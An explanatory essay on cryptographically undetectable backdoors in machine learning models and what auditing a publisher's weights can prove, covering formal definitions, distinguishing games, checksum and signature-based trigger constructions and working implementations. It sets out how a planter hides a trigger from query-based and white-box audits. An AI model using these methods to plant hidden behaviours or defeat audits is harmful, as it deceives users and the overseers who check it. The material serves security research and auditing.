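# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what an audit of a publisher's model weights can establish

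## Publishers, weights and backdoors

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the planter can produce. The model works as expected on all other inputs, so ordinary testing gives users no reason to suspect it. For years, some researchers devised new ways to hide backdoors while others devised new ways to find them. Then Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some settings and under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even a test that reads the whole model. Their theorems concern fairly simple models, and how far they extend to the large language models now in use is disputed. The dispute matters to auditors, who examine released models for planted behaviours, especially when the publisher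 that trained and released the model may be dishonest.

### What a user downloads

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear functions in between. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines them as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs suit the trainer. An open-weight model is one whose publisher posts the weights for anyone to copy.

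GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), has about 750 billion weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). At one byte per weight, the download is about 750 gigabytes. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, offers the files and a few lines of code that load them. The user can then run the model on private machines without ever contacting the publisher again.

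An auditor with these files has white-box access, meaning they can see the model's architecture and every weight. Apart from random choices at run time, the files and the short program that runs them determine everything the model will do. But nobody wrote the weights by hand, and a single weight seldom has a meaning the auditor could look up.

A model file can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when the user opens it, which is easier to deal with than a backdoor. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, cyber security agencies from eight countries recommend file formats that hold only numbers. These formats stop the malicious code but not a backdoor, which lies in what the numbers compute.

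### What a signature establishes

A checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If a user computes the fingerprint of a download and it matches the one the publisher posted, the user and the publisher have the same file. A digital signature also identifies the signer. The signer keeps a secret signing key and shares a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

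Software for signing models now exists. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes its free signing service, in which the training system obtains a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to a developer's or a workflow's account. A public log records the signing, so a rogue insider cannot quietly release a model in the company's name. IBM gives its users instructions for confirming that a particular IBM identity signed the files they hold. Google (2023) argued that signing would let users know they had the exact model that the trainer uploaded.

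A valid signature is useful because it shows that a model file is the one its publisher released, but that is all it can establish. In a passage on training data that their advice on models refers back to, the NCSC and its partner agencies point out that checksums, hashes and signatures verify integrity only against the source. These checks do not detect changes the source made before publication. If a publisher trains a backdoor into a model and then signs it, the signature will still verify, showing only that the user received the backdoored file intact.

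### Tamperers and publishers

A backdoor can enter at either stage. In the first case, a third party alters a good model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes attackers who fine-tune an existing model with poisoned data, continuing its training on examples chosen to install the behaviour they want. They can then pass the result off as the original or as a harmless variant. The defender has a strong advantage against a tamperer because the original still exists. A signature check exposes a false copy immediately, and if the altered model is openly presented as a variant, an auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference.

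In the second case, the publisher trained the behaviour in from the start, so the defender has no trusted copy to compare against, because any earlier copy came from the same publisher. The agencies note, in discussing test data, that a comparison is invalid if the reference is itself compromised, and the same applies here. They also advise organisations to take models from trusted and reputable providers, which is sound advice but doesn't help someone who already doubts the publisher.

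By late 2026 a great many users are in the second position. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they have spread well beyond China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as cheaper rivals to the closed American models. In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies already use such models widely, and that a model is hard to trace once someone has downloaded, adapted and renamed it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairmen also found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, which is much weaker than finding that anyone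 has planted anything in them. Running a model in-house keeps a company's data at home, but as the blog Educated Guesswork notes, a local model may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it. Users of models from any country have the same problem, including a ministry in Beijing that downloads an American one.

### The bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the threat with a bank that wants a loan classifier, a model that reads an application and approves or refuses it. The bank hires an outside firm, which they call Snoogle, to train it. Each application lists the customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. When the classifier arrives, the bank tests it on applications it held back. This test is easy to run and measures accuracy reliably, so Snoogle would find it hard to lie about accuracy.

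However, Snoogle also produced a secret backdoor key along with the classifier. The key lets its holder change any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle can now sell applicants this change as a "profile-cleaning" service. The altered application is a trigger, meaning any input, or change to an input, that activates a backdoor. The bank's trial run never includes a trigger, because genuine customers practically never enter the right digits by chance.

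In outline, the formal version has two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, takes the place of honest training and puts out a classifier h together with a key bk. The second, Activate, takes an input x and the key, and puts out a new input x′ that meets two conditions:

- x′ lies within a fixed small distance of x;
- h(x′) differs from h(x).

The backdoor is dangerous because Activate works on any x its user supplies. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of notes from a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, who co-authored the 2022 paper, mentions a cruder kind of sabotage in which a trainer makes the classifier err on everybody from a particular zip code. This planted behaviour would also be harmful, but no key protects it. A bank that thought to test the zip code would find it, whereas to find Snoogle's backdoor by testing, the bank would have to produce inputs that only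 Snoogle knows how to make.

In a language model, the trigger could be a phrase in a prompt or a string in a document the model reads, rather than a small change to an existing input. The planted behaviour could be insecure code instead of a wrong yes or no. These cases also fit the looser definition that the NCSC and its partners use, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave abnormally while it otherwise performs normally.

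### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Honest classifiers also make odd mistakes on slightly altered inputs. An adversarial example is an input x′ close to some x on which the model gives the wrong answer, and researchers have found such examples in classifiers of every sort. No one needs to have planted them. Vaikuntanathan and his co-writers give a geometric reason why they are to be expected. Take inputs that are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and a classifier that errs on a small share of them, μ. By an inequality due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand, the share of all strings that lie within b bit-flips of some error is at least

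1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ.

For strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier that errs on one in a hundred, the formula puts 99 percent of strings within about 300 flips of an error. Changing about 3 percent of the bits is therefore enough to turn nearly any correctly classified input into one that the classifier gets wrong. The argument assumes independent bits, which real photographs and loan applications don't have, and it covers almost all inputs rather than every one. Still, it suggests that adversarial examples are a normal feature of models with many input dimensions.

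Anyone with enough patience may find and exploit a natural adversarial example, but finding a backdoor's triggers requires the key. Natural adversarial examples also typically need a change of order √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, while Goldwasser and colleagues build backdoors that need only about d^ε, where the planter can make ε as small as desired. Backdoors also do not depend on any weakness in honest training. Even if a training method guaranteed that its classifiers had no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could return a classifier that looked just like the method's output but had a trigger close to every input.

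Finding an input on which the classifier behaves strangely is weak evidence of a backdoor, because honestly trained classifiers also behave strangely on many inputs. A thorough search that finds no such input does little to rule out a backdoor, because a classifier with a well-made one would pass the same search.

### The cryptography behind the proofs

When cryptographers say that no test can find a backdoor, they mean that no efficient algorithm can. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its problem, and it may make random choices. Such algorithms are said to run in probabilistic polynomial time. For a problem of size n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer.

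The n in these expressions is usually the security parameter, which sets how hard the scheme is to break. One can think of it as the length of the secret key in bits. Increasing n adds modestly to the key holders' work but enormously to an attacker's.

No scheme can reduce an attacker's chance of success to zero, because a guess can always be lucky. Cryptographers therefore require the chance to be negligible, meaning that for every polynomial p it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. By this standard 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. The standard is set this way because an efficient attacker can try repeatedly. A chance of 1/n¹⁰ adds up to near certainty over a few times n¹⁰ attempts, which still counts as efficient, whereas a chance of 2⁻ⁿ remains negligible over any polynomial number of attempts. With a 128-bit secret, an auditor who made a billion guesses a second for a hundred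 years would have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of success.

Most of cryptography starts from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm that is given only f(x), for a randomly chosen x, has a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. The cryptographic hash functions used for file checksums are familiar candidates. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem by showing that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Cryptographers therefore assume that one-way functions exist. This is a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely trusted claim that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. It is modest by the standards of the field, and it is enough for digital signatures and for the most general of the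 backdoors in the 2022 paper.

Other results rely on specific problems being hard to solve. One family of problems concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. The task is to find the shortest step from one grid point to another, or just to estimate its length. This is easy in two dimensions, but no efficient method is known in hundreds of dimensions, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume that none exists even for quantum computers. The designers of post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to resist attacks by such computers, make the same assumption.

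A proof by reduction connects an assumption about grids to a claim about neural networks. It starts by supposing that somebody has built an efficient detector that flags backdoored models noticeably more often than clean ones. The prover then takes a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as telling whether a list of numbers is purely random or has a faint hidden pattern, and gives a recipe that turns a random list into a clean model and a patterned list into a backdoored one. Anyone given a list could run the recipe, pass the resulting model to the detector, and answer "patterned" if the detector flags it. This procedure is efficient and beats guessing on the hard problem, so if the problem really is hard, the detector cannot exist.

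The argument holds however the detector works, whether it is a statistical test on the weights, a tool for interpreting neurons, an AI system that does the auditing or a method that nobody has invented yet. Earlier claims of undetectability lacked this generality because they were based on a backdoor getting past the detectors of the day. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a detector could succeed against their white-box constructions only by solving a lattice problem, or another problem believed to be hard, in the process.

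The guarantee holds only for models made by the recipe in the proof, so it does not cover a backdoor that a publisher plants in some other way. It also describes what happens as n grows, so it may leave open whether n is large enough in a model of a given size. Finally, it depends on the assumption, so a fast algorithm for lattice problems would leave every backdoor that relies on their hardness without a proof of undetectability.

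## What "undetectable" means

A proof by reduction starts by assuming a detector that flags backdoored models noticeably more often than clean ones. A definition of undetectability must specify which clean models the backdoored ones are compared with, what the detector may examine, and how much more often counts as noticeable. Cryptographers have made these choices differently, so a backdoor can be undetectable under one definition and easy to find under another.

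### Honest training and its imitation

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution D, such as past loan applications with the right decisions attached, and outputs a classifier h. Train makes random choices, such as the starting weights, so two runs on the same data produce different classifiers. The definition therefore concerns all the classifiers Train might produce and how likely each one is.

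Backdoor draws its examples from the same distribution as Train and outputs a classifier h̃ along with the key. If the classifier outputs +1 or −1, Activate must change an input x into an x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). In a variant for models that output a score between −1 and +1, the key holder also chooses −1 or +1 as the target, and Activate finds a nearby input whose score is within a fixed error of it. All three algorithms must run in polynomial time.

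The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, whatever the data distribution, no efficient test can tell the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. Write A(h) = 1 when a test A flags the classifier h. For every efficient A, the difference

| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] |

must be negligible in the security parameter n. The probabilities take in the random choices of the training algorithm and of the test.

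This requirement implies that Backdoor's classifiers are not noticeably less accurate than Train's, because otherwise anyone could tell them apart by measuring accuracy on fresh examples. Triggers must also be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that a trainer could meet the requirement by corrupting the training data, because statistical methods already detect the traces that such poisoning tends to leave.

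### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers often present such a requirement as a game. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes the game for classifiers roughly as follows.

1. A challenger draws a clean model and flips a fair coin.
2. On heads, the challenger leaves the model alone. On tails, the challenger runs the backdoor attack on it.
3. The challenger hands the result, weights included, to the auditor.
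4. The auditor answers "clean" or "backdoored", and wins if the answer is right.

The auditor may know the attack algorithm in full, but not the random choices it made, the trigger, or the output the attacker is after. Guessing wins half the time, so what counts is how far the auditor's chance of a right answer rises above one half. Let T be the rate at which the auditor's test flags backdoored models, and F the rate at which it flags clean ones. On tails the auditor is right with probability T, and on heads with probability 1 − F. Each side of the coin comes up half the time, so

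Pr[correct] = ½T + ½(1 − F),

which rearranges to

2 Pr[correct] − 1 = T − F.

The right-hand side is the test's distinguishing advantage. A test that flags 60 percent of backdoored models and 50 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1, and an auditor using it wins the game 55 percent of the time. A negative advantage is as useful as a positive one because the auditor can reverse the test's answers, so the formal definitions take the absolute value.

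A high detection rate means little by itself, because a test that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero under this formula. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) observed that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, with no report of F, the rate at which they flag clean ones. Without F, nobody can calculate a defence's advantage.

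### Access and computing power

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish kinds of undetectability by what the auditor can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it by querying the model, even when the test chooses each input based on earlier outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can detect it even with access to the model's weights and architecture. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, because a white-box auditor can also query the model, but the reverse does not hold. The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also give the white-box auditor the training data, which publishers of large language models seldom supply. Goldwasser and colleagues define a much weaker kind as well, in which the auditor sees only averages over the data distribution, such as the overall error rate. A company that picks a model by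 its benchmark scores is roughly in this position.

A toy example shows how detectability depends on the auditor's access. An honest loan classifier takes an input ending in 128 bits that it does not use. The planter picks a random value for those bits as a passphrase, stores its cryptographic hash in the model, and adds a check that flips the answer when the hash of an input's last 128 bits matches the stored one. A black-box auditor has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing the passphrase with each query, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. A white-box auditor finds a hash computation that honest training would never have put in a loan classifier.

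Both of these auditors have limited computing power. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the advantage stays small for every test, however long the test takes to run. The limit then depends on how much the two collections of models overlap. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible test flags exactly those models that Backdoor is more likely to produce than Train, and its advantage equals this distance. Pichler and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which the lowest possible error rate is one half minus half the distance.

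*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) requires the distance to tend to zero as the model grows. The first layer of its networks multiplies the input by a random matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, and the distance is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. A distance of this size is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The paper gives a quick test that gains an advantage of this order by adding up the squares of the matrix's entries. With 100 rows and 10,000 columns, the total averages 1,000,000 for a clean matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. Either total typically differs from its average by about 1,400, so an auditor who flags low totals has an advantage of only about 0.03.

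Small advantages add up when an auditor examines many models. If a publisher planted fresh backdoors of this kind in 200 such matrices, the combined shortfall would be as large as the ordinary variation, and an auditor who pooled the matrices would begin to detect it. A negligible advantage, however, stays negligible over any polynomial number of models. The guarantee of Bogdanov and colleagues covers more powerful auditors than the 2022 definition does, but allows them a slightly larger advantage. Choudhary and colleagues require less than either, only that the advantage of efficient tests tends to zero.

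### Triggers that an observer can copy

When the planter uses a backdoor, someone may record the trigger. A backdoor is non-replicable if recorded triggers do not help an observer make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two attackers without the key. One receives only the backdoored model. The other also receives triggers for as many inputs of their choice as they have time to request. Each must then produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with the triggers, there is an attacker without them whose probability of success differs only negligibly.

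The attacker with the triggers may not use one of them in the pair it submits. Otherwise the task would be trivial, since any ordinary input close to a known trigger would probably complete a valid pair. The definition compares two attackers because most classifiers have natural adversarial examples, which anyone may find. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues state a simpler version, in which nobody without the key can efficiently find a working x′. A classifier with easily found adversarial examples at the same distance would fail that version, however well the planter had built the backdoor.

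The passphrase model is replicable, because anybody who sees the passphrase once can attach it to any input. The 2022 white-box construction is also replicable, because its Activate algorithm adds the key to the input, x′ = x + bk, and an observer who has both x and x′ can recover the key by subtraction. Goldwasser and colleagues obtain non-replicability from digital signatures, in a construction that is black-box undetectable but does not try to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights. They left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. After an incident, a log that caught one trigger may be enough to show investigators how all the triggers for a replicable backdoor work.

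### The clean reference distribution

A backdoor is undetectable only relative to a clean reference distribution, which is the collection of honest models, each with its probability, from which the backdoored model must be indistinguishable. In the 2022 white-box theorems, the training algorithm, Train, determines this distribution exactly. It draws the hidden features from a known normal distribution, so an auditor with the same data could generate as many honest models as they liked and measure how often a given test flags them.

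An auditor who downloads a large language model has a single sample from an unknown distribution. To generate a second, they would need the training data in its original order, the settings, all the later fine-tuning, and enough computing power to repeat the whole run. The publisher could supply more models, but the auditor already doubts the publisher's honesty. Other publishers train their models differently, so a test that distinguishes two publishers' models may have detected only a difference in training.

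The sum-of-squares test, for example, looks for a shortfall of one part in 10,000. An honest trainer whose random numbers came out one part in 20,000 too small would produce the same shortfall with no backdoor. Comparing behaviour is also difficult. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built one of the 2022 backdoors with ordinary Python libraries. To compare it with a clean model, they used the overall rate of each answer rather than agreement on individual inputs, because two clean models with independently drawn random features already make unrelated decisions on the same input.

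Pichler and colleagues prove that even a detector that knows the clean reference distribution must, in general, also assume something about the planter. They study a planter who replaces part of the training data, and a detector that sees the training set and must work for any clean data and any poisoning, provided the two differ substantially. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and poisoning on which it does no better than chance. If the number of possible values is finite, the detector can succeed only when the training set is enormous. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, it would need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ training examples by their formula, unless clean and poisoned data never overlap. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work against particular kinds of backdoor.

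The lack of a natural reference also makes it hard to prove that a backdoor is undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues work with already trained image classifiers, for which they say no canonical distribution over clean weights exists. They accept as a reference any collection of models that do the intended task and have no planted trigger, and they build one by adding random noise to a clean model's weights, a choice open to dispute. For a released language model, then, the rate of false accusations from an auditor's test is unknown, and there is no agreed set of honest models on which to base a theorem about undetectability.

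### Detecting, eliciting, reconstructing, removing

People use "finding the backdoor" for several different achievements. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, separates four tasks:

- detection, which is deciding whether a model has a backdoor;
- elicitation, which is producing a trigger and so making the hidden behaviour appear;
- reconstruction, which is working out the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, accurately enough to predict it on nearly all inputs;
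- removal, which is getting rid of the behaviour, with or without knowledge of the rule.

In the passphrase model, an auditor who reads the weights can do all of these except elicitation. The hash check reveals the backdoor and lets the auditor test whether any given input is a trigger. Deleting the check removes the behaviour. But to produce a trigger, the auditor would have to reverse the hash function, which no efficient algorithm can do if the function is one-way.

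An auditor who can only query the same model cannot detect the backdoor, elicit it or reconstruct its rule. Removal is still easy if the auditor knows where a trigger would have to sit. For the signature-based backdoor, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that the user can overwrite the last part of every input with random bits before passing it to the model. This destroys any trigger there without the user having to decide whether the model had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions on the task, a user can mitigate or remove even undetectable backdoors using only queries.

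In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, by contrast, elicitation is possible but detection is not. Their key is a list of +1s and −1s that the first layer's matrix sends almost to zero, so adding it to an input barely changes the output. An auditor with unlimited computing power could try every such list and find one that works. But honestly generated random matrices also have lists like this, and nobody can find those efficiently either. The auditor could therefore produce the behaviour and still not know whether anyone had planted it.

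Elicitation can also succeed when reconstruction fails. If the rule concerns a writing style, for example, it covers unlimited triggers, so if an auditor finds one and blocks it, whoever planted the backdoor can write another. Kaneko therefore regards recovering the rule as the real defence against such backdoors. His theorems cover only reconstruction, and they assume the defender already has a representative sample of inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not, which someone examining a newly downloaded model does not have.

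If an efficient method could elicit some recognisable behaviour from backdoored models but not from clean ones, running it and checking for that behaviour would detect the backdoor. Any efficient elicitation method used against a white-box undetectable backdoor must therefore either fail or produce the same kind of behaviour about as often in clean models. Deciding whether a particular input is a trigger while the model is in use is a separate security game with its own rules.

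### What a pass is worth

The distinguishing advantage limits how much an audit can change anyone's mind. Suppose no efficient test has an advantage above 0.1 against a certain kind of backdoor, and an auditor's efficient test flags 5 percent of honest models. The test can then flag at most 15 percent of backdoored models, so at least 85 percent of them pass.

Suppose the auditor began with a 1 percent suspicion that the model has such a backdoor. Out of 10,000 models in that situation, 100 would be backdoored and 9,900 honest. At least 85 of the backdoored models pass, along with 9,405 of the honest ones, so a pass lowers the suspicion to about 0.9 percent at best (85 in 9,490). At most 15 backdoored models and 495 honest ones fail, so a failure raises the suspicion to no more than about 3 percent (15 in 510).

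A stricter test can make a pass worth more, but only by rejecting more honest models. These are the limits for the same advantage of 0.1 and the same initial suspicion of 1 percent:

| Honest models that pass | Backdoored models that pass, at least | Suspicion after a pass, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% |

A pass could clear a model completely only in the last row, where the test would reject nine in ten honest models. Running more tests doesn't get around the limit, because twenty efficient tests, together with any efficient rule for combining their verdicts, amount to one efficient test, which is also subject to the bound of 0.1. If the advantage is negligible rather than 0.1, a pass from any test that honest models usually pass leaves the suspicion practically unchanged.

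Every figure in this example depends on a clean reference distribution, meaning a collection of honest models from which to measure the share that pass. An auditor of a single released language model has to estimate that share from models made in other ways, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

The bound also applies only to backdoors that are hard to detect, and a dishonest publisher might have planted a cruder one. Suppose the initial 1 percent probability of a backdoor is split equally between backdoors that the test catches 95 percent of the time and backdoors that it catches 15 percent of the time. If the model passes, the total probability falls to just under 0.5 percent, and about 94 percent of what remains comes from the backdoors that are hard to detect.

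## Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is easiest to hide when the auditor can only query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show how a dishonest trainer can take any finished classifier and, without retraining it or using the training data, add a backdoor that no efficient series of queries will find. Their first, simpler version uses no cryptography, and its weakness explains why the full version needs digital signatures.

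### The checksum version

The planter leaves the original classifier, N, unchanged and adds a small circuit that reads the same input. The circuit turns each number in the input into one bit, 0 if the number is negative and 1 otherwise, and divides these bits into n groups. It then computes each group's parity, which is 1 if the group contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The planter has drawn n secret bits at random, one per group. If every parity equals the secret bit for its group, the combined model gives the answer encoded in the sign of one particular input number. Otherwise it gives N's answer.

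Suppose an input has twelve numbers in three groups of four, and the secret bits are 1, 0, 1. If the input's parities are 1, 1, 1, the planter flips the sign of any one number in the second group and the check passes. An input needs at most one flip per group, plus one to set the answer, so the planter flips at most n + 1 signs and changes no magnitudes.

A neural network can carry out this check with ordinary units. A unit that adds two bits and fires when the total reaches 2 computes "and". Similar units compute "or" and "not", and any digital circuit can be built from these three operations.

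For any input, randomly drawn secret bits match the input's parities with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 128 groups, an auditor who sends a trillion random inputs has about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of triggering the backdoor. Sending a million times as many raises the chance only to about 3 in 10²¹. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because each failed query rules out only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible secrets. A faster computer doesn't help either, because the chance depends only on the number of queries.

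However, anyone who reads the weights finds the secret bits and can trigger the backdoor at will. Someone who never sees the weights can also work out the rule from enough triggers, because parities obey simple linear equations. Snoogle's first customers could therefore learn to make triggers and sell them.

### A signature in place of the checksum

Digital signatures remove this weakness because signing and checking use different keys. When a publisher signs a model file, users check the signature with a key that cannot produce signatures. In the backdoor, the classifier checks for signatures in its own inputs.

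A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a verification key vk. Sign uses sk to turn a message m into a signature σ. Verify uses vk to accept or reject a pair (m, σ). Goldwasser and colleagues require the scheme to be strongly unforgeable, meaning that an attacker who knows vk and can obtain signatures on any messages they choose has only a negligible chance of producing a valid pair they have not already seen.

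The planter treats an input as three parts: a long part w that holds most of the content, a single bit y, and a final stretch σ as long as a signature. If h is the honestly trained classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. If +1 means "approve", Snoogle sets y to 0, uses sk to sign w and y together, and writes the signature over the last part of the application. With a 512-bit signature, this changes at most 513 bits, however long the application is.

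Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The theorem covers every procedure because the planter trains the model honestly and then adds the check. The inputs need only be longer than a signature plus one bit. One-way functions are enough because cryptographers had shown by 1990 how to build secure signatures from any one-way function.

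Cryptanalysts may still break a particular signature scheme. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a scheme under evaluation as a US standard, after about 60 hours of work. HAWK's designers then withdrew it. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes another Anthropic algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles meant to withstand quantum computers, though not those in current use. The theorem still holds if one scheme is broken, because the planter can use another. But a released model keeps the verification key it shipped with, so if cryptanalysts later break its scheme, anyone who kept the files can forge a signature and produce a trigger.

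### Why a successful test would forge a signature

The proof is a reduction. Suppose an auditor has an efficient test that uses only queries and tells h̃ from h with advantage ε. The two classifiers give the same answer to every input that lacks a valid signature, so the test must behave identically on both unless one of its queries contains one. With probability at least ε, then, the test sends such a query. Someone who has only the verification key, and wants to forge a signature, can exploit this:

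1. Train an honest classifier h.
2. Add the check to it, which requires vk but not the signing key.
3. Run the auditor's test on the result.
4. Apply Verify to each query the test sends, and stop when one passes.

This procedure is efficient and forges a signature with probability at least ε. If the scheme is unforgeable, ε is negligible, and so is the auditor's advantage.

Almost the same argument applies to someone who has the full description of h̃, including the verification key. Any input on which h̃ and h differ contains a valid signature, so finding even one such input means forging a signature. Reading the weights therefore doesn't make triggers any easier to find, provided the signature scheme is secure.

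### What a captured trigger is worth

Suppose the bank's records contain an application that Snoogle has "cleaned". An investigator who copies its signature onto another application won't trigger the backdoor, because the signature covers the contents of the first. Changing the requested answer fails too, because the bit y is part of the signed message. Van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, explains that if the model read its answer from a character outside the signed message, anyone with one trigger could make another by changing that character. Strong unforgeability also prevents an outsider from turning one valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message, which is possible in some schemes and would count as a new trigger.

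To prove non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues consider an observer who has collected many triggers and then finds a new pair of close inputs to which the model gives different answers. The new input cannot contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so the pair must be a natural adversarial example. The planter's triggers gave the observer no advantage in finding it, because the observer could have generated a new pair of keys, put the new verification key into a copy of the model, and made practice triggers with the new signing key.

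A captured trigger can be given away by the model's answers to similar inputs. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that nearly all the inputs around it get the ordinary answer, so the model responds differently to the trigger than to almost every slight variation of it.

### Seeing the check without being able to pass it

Anyone who reads the weights can see the signature check. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Michael Kim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, suggests that the check might be a few lines of Python attached to the network. An auditor who finds those lines learns where the signature goes, which verification key the model uses and what happens when a signature passes. The auditor can also edit a copy of the model so that the check always accepts, and watch the planted behaviour appear.

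As with the passphrase model, though, detecting the backdoor does not let the auditor trigger it in the model as released. This matters if the auditor has to convince someone else, because if the auditor demonstrates the behaviour on an edited copy, the publisher can argue that the edit caused it.

The claim that a reader of the weights cannot trigger the backdoor depends on the theorem's treatment of inputs as strings of bits. Neural networks compute with real numbers, and the cryptographer Adi Shamir argues that this can make a secure check insecure. Shamir's slides for *Deep Neural Cryptography* give the example of a single unit that fires only on one secret string of n bits. With inputs of 0 and 1, finding the string takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries. If the network also accepts other numbers, n queries are enough. For each query, the attacker sets every input to 0.5 and raises one of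 them by n. The unit fires only if the secret bit in that position is 1.

Shamir and three co-authors developed the point in a paper of the same name. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) broke the natural neural-network version of AES, a standard cipher, with a 100 percent success rate, and then devised a protected version with a proof of security. Its extra layers push each input towards 0 or 1 and force the output to zero when an input is too close to halfway between them. Shamir's slides extend the method to signature checks, so that anyone who finds real numbers that pass the protected check can convert them into a valid signature made of ordinary bits.

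That proof assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. Kim and Lee (2026) used rounding to recover the whole secret key from the protected network for AES-128, the version of the cipher with a 128-bit key, in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*. The attack took 128 queries and worked in all four number formats they tried. They blocked it with a small change, but it remains open whether any such network has a proof that holds under rounding. Both attacks recover a cipher's secret key, which a signature check doesn't contain, and neither paper reports forging a signature this way. Still, an auditor who finds a check built from network units has reason to try inputs other than 0 and 1.

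### Working versions

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attached a signature check to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The attacker writes a short message and its signature into the lowest-order bits of pixels at fixed positions, which changes the colours too little for anyone to see. A separate program extracts these bits from each image and, if the signature is valid, swaps the classifier's scores so that a wrong class ranks first. Ngo and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

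| Test images | Clean model | Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | Backdoored model, valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

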